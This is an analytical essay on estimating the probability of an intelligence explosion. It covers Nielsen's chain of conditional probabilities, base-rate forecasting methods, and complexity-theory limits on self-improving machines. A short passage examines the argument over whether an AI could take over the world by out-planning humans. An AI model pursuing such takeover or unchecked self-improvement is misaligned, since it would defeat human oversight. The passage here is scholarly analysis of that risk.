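
One reader complained that the equation ignored energy, raw materials and the future of Moore's law. Nielsen replied that the equation is an identity, like (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². A shortage of energy might be a good reason to put a lower number into it, but couldn't make the equation false.

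### Nielsen's ranges

Nielsen gave each part a range of probabilities, from the lowest a reasonable sceptic could believe to the highest a reasonable enthusiast could believe. He then multiplied the low values together and the high values together.

| | Lowest | Highest | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
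| Product | 0.002 | 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

The estimated probability of the singularity therefore ranges from 0.2 percent to about 73 percent. Nielsen considered both ends extreme and expected a moderate person to land somewhere between 1 and 50 percent. He was struck by the 0.2 percent, because it meant that even someone who took the most sceptical position he thought reasonable on every step would have to give the singularity a one-in-500 chance, which is too high to dismiss something so momentous as nonsense.

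Nielsen left out inputs such as 0.01 and 0.99 because people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Nielsen thought that anyone who put p(A) at 0.01 would need a deep insight into how human thought works and differs from computing, and that nobody had one. The physicist Roger Penrose had speculated that intelligence might depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen believed that even Penrose would admit the argument was uncertain. Anyone who put p(A) at 0.99 would have to rule out every unknown obstacle, as well as a major collapse of civilisation, which Nielsen thought had at least a few percent chance of happening over a century.

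This argument is good for single steps but has an odd consequence for the whole chain. Someone at the bottom of the range is 99.8 percent sure that the singularity won't happen, much surer than Nielsen lets anyone be about A or B, while someone at the top is only 73 percent sure that it will. Some of this imbalance is legitimate, because three uncertain events are less likely together than any one of them is alone. But anyone who distrusts extreme numbers should also distrust a probability of 0.002 and ask whether they would bet at those odds.

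The end points are also unusual because a person reaches them only by choosing the lowest or the highest value for all three inputs. If the inputs vary independently and every value in Nielsen's ranges is equally likely, they average 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, and their product averages 0.1375, or about 14 percent. About 98 percent of all combinations then give an answer between 1 and 50 percent, which is Nielsen's moderate range. Real opinions aren't independent, since people who expect human-level machines often expect the rest too. If the three inputs rose and fell together perfectly, the product would average about 21 percent.

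### Are the ranges arbitrary?

An anonymous reader suspected the answer came from the method alone. If Nielsen thought all reasonable probabilities lay between one-fifth and four-fifths, then the product of any three had to lie between the cubes of those numbers, whatever the subject. Nielsen denied thinking this and said it was easy to find events whose probability he would put outside that range.

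The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are meant only for questions on which nobody knows enough to give a more extreme probability. They don't apply to the orbiting teapot, because people know enough about missions to Saturn to give it a probability far below 0.1. It would therefore be wrong to split the teapot's journey into three steps and give each at least 0.1. The reader who had raised the teapot example became somewhat less sure that the singularity was "tosh".

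Another reader argued that Nielsen had it backwards, and that the less a person knows, the wider the range should be. By that reasoning, an honest range for p(A) would run from one in a billion to one minus one in a billion. But a credence of one in a billion is a strong opinion. A person who held it would think it fair to win $1 if human-level machines never came and lose almost a billion dollars if they did, and someone who knows very little shouldn't want that bet.

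The exact limits are still a matter of judgement. If a sceptic may put A and B at 0.03 instead of 0.1, the bottom of the range falls from 0.2 percent to about 0.02 percent, and the research on overconfidence doesn't show which minimum is right. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, thought 0.99 was the reasonable value for p(A), barring the destruction of civilisation, because he couldn't see how people would reach 2100 with advanced biotechnology without having made an artificial mind.

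Readers also asked why a sceptic could put p(C|B) as low as 0.2, since machines far more intelligent than people would surely change the world. Nielsen found this objection very plausible and had been tempted to set a higher floor. He kept 0.2 because he had met sceptics who thought such machines would take no interest in us, or that a shortage of theoretical discoveries isn't the main thing holding civilisation back. He said he wouldn't quibble much with a floor of 0.5, which would raise the bottom of his overall range to 0.5 percent.

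### Adding more steps

The longest argument in the thread was about the number of steps. An anonymous reader proposed adding a step between B and C, in which the new machines care about the physical world rather than retreat into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen answered that this would not change the estimate. If the new step is B′, then p(C|B) = p(C|B′) × p(B′|B), so anyone who splits p(C|B) in two must choose two numbers that multiply to the original value.

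The reader replied that people don't choose numbers that way. If both new parts get Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for p(C|B) becomes 0.04 to 0.81, so the answer depends on how many steps someone happened to write down.

Nielsen responded with an example. Suppose A1 is the event that people build human-level machines, and a sceptic adds four further steps before A counts as achieved, such as someone letting the machines run freely. If each further step has a probability of one-half, the sceptic's p(A) is one-sixteenth of p(A1). The sceptic then has to defend a 15-in-16 chance that, if people do build such machines, something stops the machines from operating freely. Nielsen thought that number absurd, because he knew of virtually no important technology that anyone had kept locked away for long. The nearest case he could think of was RSA encryption, which intelligence agencies had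 for a while before the public did, and even they had shared it among themselves.

The reader offered counterexamples. Governments have mostly kept nuclear weapons to themselves, as the United States did for a time with the most accurate GPS signals. The ancient Greeks had a working steam engine and gears, but nobody combined them into a steamship. The reader then wrote out a chain of about eight steps, in which people have to avoid catastrophe, invent the right software, build powerful enough hardware, find someone with the permission and motivation to put them together, and leave the machine running long enough to learn. Nielsen calculated that the middle of this chain implied a 99 percent chance that nobody would successfully run a working AI even if someone knew how to design one. While preparing the essay, he had tried chains with smaller steps himself, and couldn't get p(A) far below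 0.1 without an implausible number somewhere.

Nielsen wins this part of the argument, but the reader is right that the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 can't apply to every step a person might think of. If A splits into three equally likely parts that must all happen, and p(A) lies between 0.1 and 0.9, each part must have a probability between 0.46 and 0.97. A person who refuses to go above 0.9 for any part can't get above 0.73 for A. So anyone who uses such limits must first decide how big a step they apply to, and Nielsen's choice of three steps is a convention.

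### When multiplying misleads

The essay *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes a famous case of the mistake that worried the anonymous reader. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64, or just under 2 percent. By late the following March, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination, while multiplying Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages gave 25 percent.

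A forecaster has to estimate each probability in a chain as if all the earlier steps had happened. If Trump had won the early contests, he would have been a much stronger candidate than most people thought in 2015, so his chances at the later stages should have been higher too. Silver knew this rule, but it is hard to imagine a surprising success vividly enough to revise every estimate that depends on it. This mistake explains only part of his low figure. If he had kept his even chances for the first four stages and used the markets' 75 percent for the last two, his starting estimate would still have been less than 5 percent.

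People also tend to choose middling probabilities. Suppose every step in a chain has a true probability of 0.95, but a forecaster who is afraid of seeming overconfident says 0.9. Over three steps, the forecaster gets 0.73 instead of 0.86, which is a tolerable error. Over ten steps, the forecaster gets 0.35 instead of 0.60. One of Nielsen's readers concluded that it would be better to ask people directly for their probability of the singularity, because small biases accumulate at every step. Yudkowsky, quoted in the essay on Silver, goes further and calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

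There is a little evidence against that verdict. The blogger niplav (2024) had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, answer 100 questions from a forecasting site both by giving a probability directly and by listing the necessary steps, giving each a conditional probability and multiplying. The direct answers scored −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206, where zero is perfect and lower is worse. niplav had thought it 75 percent likely that the direct answers would do better. He later suggested that multiplying does push answers towards zero, but that writing out the steps makes the forecaster think harder, which helps more than the bias hurts. The test used one weak model and had no condition in which the model thought for longer before answering directly, so it is weak evidence about a question with a deadline in 2111. It does suggest that Silver's objection isn't enough reason to abandon the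 method.

A sensible compromise is to estimate the probability of a singularity both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If someone's direct estimate is 0.30 but their three steps multiply to 0.05, at least one of their four numbers is wrong, and they can look for the error.

### Other routes to the same outcome

Silver's list also treated an optional stage as a required one. His sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid one. Treating an optional stage as required makes the final estimate too low, even if the probability given to each stage is correct.

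Nielsen's formula avoids this problem by defining C as something that comes about through B. But most people who ask about the singularity care about whether the transformation happens, not how, and for them the chain omits other routes. With the average inputs, the chain gives about 14 percent, and B doesn't happen in half of the cases where A does. If vast numbers of machines no cleverer than people still transform the world as thoroughly in one-fifth of those cases, this route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which raises the probability of the transformation to about 19 percent. Anyone who thinks biologists might cause it without computers would need to add more.

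Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can also mislead, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If an enthusiast lists ten routes to the singularity and gives each a cautious-sounding 5 percent, they add up to 50 percent, but if the true figure for each is 1 percent, the total should have been 10 percent. Adding is also correct only when no two routes can both happen. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. The essay notes that people rarely show this calculation. They more often say that "the case is disjunctive", meaning that it could come true in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

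### Laplace's rule of succession

Another method ignores the steps and estimates the probability from how long people have waited for the event. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening on each trial, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has failed to happen in N trials, his rule gives it a probability of 1/(N + 2) on the next one. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes.

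To apply the rule to an intelligence explosion, count each year as a trial and start in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Seventy years have passed without an explosion, so the chance of one next year is 1/72. The chance of getting through the next ten years without one is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

which leaves about 12 percent for an explosion within ten years.

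Someone else might start counting in 2012, when neural networks began their rapid rise, because they think earlier research had little chance of success. That gives fourteen failures, and the chance of ten more is 15/25, or 0.6. The probability of an explosion within ten years is then 40 percent, even though both people agree on everything that has happened since 1956.

The start date matters because, under Laplace's rule, N failures in a row leave an even chance that the event happens within the next N + 1 trials. If each year counts as one trial, 70 years of failure leave an even chance of success within the next 71 years, so the chance within ten years is low. After only 14 years of failure, there is an even chance within the next 15, so the chance within ten years is much higher. If the real attempt began only in 2025, when AI systems were starting to do useful work on AI research, there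 has been one failure, and the chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years is 10/12, or 83 percent.

The rule gives too high a number on so little evidence because it assigns the event a probability of one-half before the first trial, when N is zero. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI development, shows in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* where this assumption leads. In 2003, the rule would have given even odds that the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, would collapse within a year. It would also have given even odds that the Dartmouth researchers would build a human-level machine in their first year. The starting assumption matters less as failures accumulate, but it still largely determines the estimate when the record is short.

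The rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. They have the same data but started from different assumptions about how likely an earthquake was. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. If T years have passed without the event, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T).

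This formula puts the probability of an intelligence explosion in the next ten years at 12.5 percent if the count starts in 1956 and about 42 percent if it starts in 2012. The result still depends on the starting year, though it no longer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is as aggressive as Laplace's rule and works worst when people have been watching only a short time for an event they had good reason to expect would take long. This is the case for an intelligence explosion if the count starts in 2012.

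### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. This is close to Nielsen's event A. Laplace's rule, with yearly trials from 1956, gave 20 percent, but it assumes even odds on the first trial. Davidson replaced those odds with a more believable probability.

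In the simplest form of Davidson's method, the forecaster chooses a probability of 1/M for the first year. After n years of failure, the probability for the next year is 1/(M + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where M is 2. If M is 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly probability only from 1/300 to 1/364, because a forecaster who didn't expect quick success learns little from those failures. The method therefore gives little support to the argument that AI must be far off because researchers have been failing since the 1950s.

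It also solves most of the problem with the start date. The table applies the formula to an event that hasn't happened by 2026 and gives the probability that it will happen in the next ten years.

| Probability in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The estimate depends heavily on the first-year probability and, once that is low, hardly at all on the start date. To choose the probability, Davidson looked at the histories of comparable efforts. He listed eleven ambitious technologies and scientific goals that serious fields had set out to achieve and did, in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he read this as suggesting about 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a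 year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the figure should be below 1/130. He called all of these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. His best guess was 1/300, which gave AGI a 4 percent chance by 2036.

He then questioned whether each year should count as one trial, since far more people work on AI in a recent year than did in 1960, with far more computing power. His central estimate rose to 8 percent when he counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, and to about 15 percent when he counted increases in computing power, because so much of the total effort would fall in the years just ahead. Averaging over these versions, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

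Davidson also tested what happens when AGI requires several independent steps. He kept the probability of success within the first hundred years fixed, so that extra steps couldn't lower it, and assumed nothing about how many steps were already complete. His estimate rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two steps and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rose because a project with many steps almost never succeeds in its early decades, which leaves more of the fixed total for later. Extra steps lower a forecast only if they make the forecaster think the whole project is harder, or if the forecaster knows that several are still unfinished.

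His 8 percent is now of historical interest. He designed the method to use only the effort spent and the lack of success so far, and he listed ignoring evidence about how close researchers are as a weakness. That evidence was thin in 1970, but by 2026 people can watch AI systems do much of the work that AGI was supposed to do. This should affect a forecast of A far more than the choice between 1/100 and 1/1000. A prior of this kind remains more useful for an intelligence explosion, for which there is almost no evidence to draw on.

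### Roodman's fit to economic history

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used estimates of the world's yearly economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to project how the economy might grow. Over that period, output tended to grow faster as it got larger. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

In his model, without its random part, the growth rate is proportional to *y*ᴮ, where *y* is output. The exponent *B* is unrelated to Nielsen's event B. If it is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If it is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands and the curve has a vertical asymptote. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates the exponent at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate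 by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. If the latest doubling took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. The infinitely many doublings after the latest one would fit into about 41 years, which puts the asymptote near 2060. Roodman's full fit gives a median of 2047, give or take 16 years. This date is earlier partly because the economy has grown more slowly since 1990 than the long-run pattern implies.

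Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks, such as plagues and wars, would make the asymptote possible but not inevitable. In simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the shocks changed the timing by thousands of years. One history reached the asymptote by 3000 BCE, and others hadn't reached it by 5000 CE. But in simulations starting from the 2019 economy, the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

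That number assumes that the equation is correct, so it isn't a reasonable credence. Roodman notes that his calculations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who gives the pattern a 10 percent chance of continuing would use the model to arrive at a probability of about 5 percent for an asymptote by 2047, and the 10⁶⁹ figure would hardly affect that result.

There are good reasons to keep the 10 percent estimate low. Roodman built on a 1960 model in which population reached infinity in 2026. In that model, population growth kept speeding up, but actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then halved. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that models fitted to the early growth of anything naturally fail this way. The population model failed because, above a certain income, people stopped having more children as they got richer.

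In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson accepted this but kept part of the model. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs more and more people looking for them, so it isn't surprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. But if extra output could again produce extra people, the feedback would return and growth could accelerate. Machines that do research might take the place of those extra people, and Roodman named AI as the most plausible cause of another acceleration. He read the model's asymptote as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and might shoot up or collapse, for instance by exhausting natural resources. He didn't expect output to become infinite.

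His work is therefore a reason not to treat steady growth as the only normal future. It doesn't give a probability for any of Nielsen's three steps, because an economic boom could have a cause other than machines improving themselves, and machines could improve themselves for years before world output grew faster.

### The chain in 2026

Nielsen's hundred years end in January 2111, so 84 years remain. Ord contrasts two forecasts that were far apart by the standards of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who helped adapt Laplace's rule, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. That median leaves half of the probability for later years, but 2045 is still more than six decades before Nielsen's deadline. Surveys of experts give a wider spread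 of dates, but a sceptical estimate of 0.1 or 0.2 for A has become hard to defend.

Suppose a reasonable person now puts p(A) between 0.90 and 0.98, leaving the rest for a collapse of civilisation, a lasting ban on research or an obstacle that nobody has noticed. With Nielsen's other ranges unchanged, the extreme sceptic's estimate rises ninefold to 1.8 percent (0.90 × 0.1 × 0.2), while the extreme enthusiast's rises only slightly, to 79 percent (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each input is drawn independently and uniformly from its range, the average estimate rises from 14 percent to 26 percent.

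The two remaining steps aren't equally uncertain. When a reader remarked that the world had already become unrecognizable to his mother, Nielsen explained that C is about machines superseding humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. On that reading, C follows almost automatically from B, since B is the claim that machines become far more intelligent than people. With p(C|B) close to one, the answer is nearly the same as p(B|A), and runs from about 9 to 88 percent. Someone who wants C to mean a transformed society still has to estimate p(C|B), and can reasonably doubt that superhuman machines would transform society quickly.

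The arrival of human-level machines wouldn't by itself raise p(B|A), which already assumes them, but the date would matter. In 2011, a person estimating p(B|A) had to allow for A coming in 2100 and leaving B only a decade. If A comes in 2030, B has eighty years, and its probability should be somewhat higher. How A comes about matters too. Silver mistakenly judged the later stages from the world he knew in 2015, and anyone who chose a value for p(B|A) in 2011 had to imagine human-level machines without knowing how people would build them. They now know a good deal about what such machines cost to train, how much of the research they can do and what slows them down, and can put those facts into a model of the feedback. If the model leads them to raise p(B|A) from 0.1 to 0.2, their probability of a singularity doubles, whereas raising p(A) from 0.90 to 0.98 would increase it by less than a tenth.

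## What complexity theory rules out and what it does not

A theorem could settle p(B|A), the chance of rapid self-improvement once human-level machines exist, more firmly than any trend. If someone proved that no machine can improve itself quickly and far, the probability would be zero. Nobody has proved this, but theorists have proved or conjectured several limits on what computers can do, and each can be used to argue against an intelligence explosion. The strength of each argument depends on whether anyone has proved the limit and whether a self-improving machine would ever reach it.

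### How cost grows with size

Complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a host has n possible dinner guests and the guest list must meet a set of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carl comes". Each condition has up to three parts, and any one of them is enough to satisfy it. The host could try every guest list, but each guest either comes or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ lists. Checking whether any three guests share a birthday takes much less work, because there are fewer than n³ groups of three. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the difference in running time quickly becomes enormous as the number of guests grows.

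| Guests | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.7 milliseconds | 39 billion years |

A problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles as examples of NP problems. The host's problem, which theorists call 3-SAT, is also in NP, since anyone can check a guest list by reading through the conditions.

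Some problems in NP turn out to be easier than they looked. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, which showed that it is also in P. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. The problem 3-SAT is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for all the rest. Most theorists think no such algorithm exists.

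All of this concerns worst-case hardness, the amount of computation needed to solve the most difficult instances of a problem. When theorists call 3-SAT hard, they mean that no known program is fast on every possible set of conditions. Ordinary dinner parties may never produce the difficult sets, and a host with forty guests and three conditions can find a list in a minute. Anyone who cites a hardness result therefore has to show that the hard cases are the ones that matter. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions to problems of ever-growing size. That conclusion is too strong, since banks protect their transactions with problems that are hard in practice as well as in the worst case.

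### Minds of a different kind

Aaronson's doubt about minds as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs comes from a comparison with simpler machines. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. It can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. A Turing machine, the model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can do this easily because it has unlimited paper to write on. Aaronson explains in *The Singularity Is Far* that no third kind of machine is as far beyond Turing machines as they are beyond finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, although some do it slowly.

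Mathematicians have proved this property, called universality, for all the standard models of a general-purpose computer. They have not proved that nobody will ever build a machine that can compute something these models cannot, but that hypothesis is very well supported. Even quantum computers would only run some calculations faster.

If people are already above the threshold, then someone with enough time and paper could follow any machine's reasoning step by step, though Aaronson concedes that this might take a very long time. If some people thought ten thousand times faster than the rest of us, he writes, we could understand the history they made only by playing it in "extreme slow motion". At that ratio, one day of their thinking would take 27 years to replay. Someone working by hand at one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce a single second's work by a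 computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Universality therefore limits the kinds of problem that machines can solve, but not how fast they solve them. Given enough storage, a home computer from the 1980s is also universal, but it is far slower than a modern data centre. A person can also follow every step of a computation without understanding it. For example, a patient beginner could work through a chess program by hand and have no idea why its move was good.

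None of the three versions of B requires a new kind of mind. Even the strong version requires only a machine that solves problems that specialists had failed to solve for a year, and it might do that by being faster. Universality is evidence only against a singularity that people could never follow even in principle. It also gives A some support, because if a computer can simulate everything the brain does, people and machines do not differ in kind.

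### Checking a successor

Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the theorem to self-improvement. They ask whether a machine could perfectly test if a proposed successor performs well enough to count as an improvement.

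No program can correctly determine in every case whether another program is an improvement, because such a test would also solve Turing's halting problem, which is unsolvable. Given any program X, one can write a new program that runs X and then, if X stops, behaves like an excellent AI. If X never stops, the new program never does anything useful. Anyone who could always tell whether the new program was an improvement could therefore also tell whether X stops.

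But a machine looking for a successor can ignore the programs it can't assess and choose among the rest. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that works this way. One part does the machine's ordinary work while another searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its environment and the rewards it should collect. It may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that switching to the new version will bring more expected reward than not switching, which includes the option of searching further and finding something better later. If the axioms are consistent, any change that passes this test is the best one available by the machine's own standards.

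The Gödel machine avoids Rice's theorem by making only changes it can prove are useful, so it can miss excellent changes that have no proof. If it found no proofs, it would never change. Its guarantee also depends on its axioms, and nobody knows how to write accurate axioms for a messy environment. Zhang and colleagues note that people who build practical systems have abandoned proof for tests. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that directs a language model and judges the results with outside benchmarks.

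A machine would face another difficulty if it tried to approve a successor permanently by proving that everything the successor proves will be true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms are sound, and Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do that. Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate trust over a limited period.

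These theorems also apply to human engineers, who have no general method for deciding whether a change to an AI system is an improvement. They have still improved AI systems for decades by trying changes and measuring the results, and undecidability does not prevent machines from doing the same. It does mean that no one can guarantee that every change is an improvement, so a harmful one could pass all the tests.

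Smaller improvements also take more testing to confirm, and halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. Suppose the current system succeeds on 50 percent of tasks and a new version on 52 percent. To be reasonably sure that the difference isn't luck, a tester needs to run each version on about 5,000 tasks. If the new version succeeds on only 51 percent, the tester needs about 20,000 tasks per version.

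### Exponential search

Suppose finding a better AI design means searching through 2ⁿ possibilities, where a larger n allows a better design. A computer that can take 2⁶⁰ steps in the time available can handle n = 60. A computer a million times faster can handle only n = 80, because a million is about 2²⁰. Another millionfold increase raises n to 100. If AI research is like this, a machine could make itself vastly faster but hardly get any better at designing its successor.

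A better algorithm can multiply the largest n a computer can handle, rather than just adding to it as faster hardware does. If someone finds a method that takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ, the original computer can go from n = 60 to n = 120, which is a bigger gain than a millionfold increase in speed would give. Halving the exponent again raises the limit to 240. The pessimistic argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that such algorithms will run out.

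Until October 2026, a well-known conjecture provided one. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In other words, people could keep reducing the exponent only down to some fixed fraction of n. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by AI, that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from smaller factors, it is 2 raised to the power

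constant × n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n falls towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c, but it falls very slowly. If the constant is one and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million guests is still 97 percent of n. For 2¹⁰⁰ guests, far more than any computer could list, it is 66 percent. Tamindir's Turkish report *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* says Anthropic's paper explicitly states that its result implies nothing about solving such problems in practice.

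The proofs haven't made machines noticeably better at searching, but they have removed a reason to believe in a lower bound on search time. They are also a warning about arguments that depend on conjectures, since hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised by the result, while Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated.

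P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. The new algorithm doesn't settle it, because its running time is still far above polynomial. That November, Anthropic and OpenAI independently settled a related question, VP versus VNP, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979 as a version of P versus NP for calculations with polynomials. They proved that the two classes differ, so some of these calculations have no efficient method of the kind Valiant considered. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the result may bring P versus NP closer to a solution but that solving it will probably take new ideas, as РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports. Other announcements warrant caution, since journals have published bad hardness proofs before. Aaronson called one such paper, "SAT requires exhaustive search", nonsense.

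The answer to P versus NP would matter less for an intelligence explosion than it might seem. *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, lists the design and training of AI systems among the things that a practical proof of P = NP could transform. But a proof might not yield a practical algorithm. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size 10. If P and NP differ, as most theorists expect, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but all the progress in AI so far has happened without one.

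### Getting round hard problems

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen disputes the claim that AI will stay weak because the computation it needs rises steeply as problems get larger. He thinks the claim depends on many questionable premises and leaves out extra resources, constant factors and the large effects of small advantages. For example, the computation two programs need can grow at the same rate even though one needs only a thousandth as much at every problem size. Hard problems also often have easier substitutes.

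Connecting towns with the shortest possible network of cable is an example. The hard part is deciding where to put junctions between the towns. For four towns at the corners of a square with sides of one kilometre, the best network has two junctions and is 2.73 kilometres long. A planner who allows no extra junctions can lay cable along three sides, which takes three kilometres. A computer can easily solve this simpler problem even for a million towns, and the resulting network is never more than twice as long as the shortest possible one. The planner could also restrict the problem if all the towns lie along one valley, or avoid it by using radio.

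AI researchers make the same kind of substitution. They need only a design that is better than the last, not the best possible one, and nobody has shown that finding it involves the worst cases of any hard problem. Complexity theory therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Each improvement may still take more work than the last, since approximate methods can also give smaller and smaller gains, and only measurement can show whether they do.

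Branwen's point about small advantages is sound, but it is evidence about what superhuman machines could do, not about how quickly machines will improve themselves. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each game has about an 84 percent chance of winning more than half of 101 games, and a 99.9 percent chance of winning more than half of 1,001. A machine only slightly better than people could therefore beat them consistently in a long enough contest. This is a reason to expect great changes from modestly superhuman machines, and so to raise p(C|B) or the probability of a transformation without B.

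### Planning far ahead

In 2022 the theoretical computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra computing power helps less the further ahead one has to plan, because the world is unpredictable and small errors build up. If errors in a forecast double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in the starting measurements extends the forecast by only about twenty days. They expected AI to excel at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback. People who used such systems as tools could then compete with an AI that pursued long-term goals, because neither side could predict very far ahead.

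They were arguing mainly against the idea that an AI could take over the world by out-planning everyone, and the argument has some force there. It is much weaker against an intelligence explosion, because improving AI can be a series of short tasks. A system can propose a change, train a small model, measure the result and keep whatever works, without predicting what its successors will look like in ten years.

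Theoretical computer science itself includes tasks of this kind, because a proof is hard to find but a computer can check it. According to The News International, Impagliazzo told reporters after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved that he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain their thinking, and he worried that people might end up mainly verifying what AI discovers.

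### Learning from one's own output

A machine that can write unlimited text might seem able to train its successor on that text and repeat the process indefinitely. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this isn't enough. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different texts, and R the probabilities that its successor gives. Ordinary training penalises the successor for giving a low probability to a text that the old model produced. Its average penalty is

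H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures how much the successor differs from the old model and is zero only when R = Q. The successor with the lowest penalty is therefore an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, the copy will too.

A student trained on a limited number of samples can be worse than a copy. Zenil and colleagues consider a simple model in which each generation consists of N samples drawn from the one before. They measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ, which falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation. With 100 samples, half the diversity is lost after about 69 generations, and rare answers tend to disappear first.

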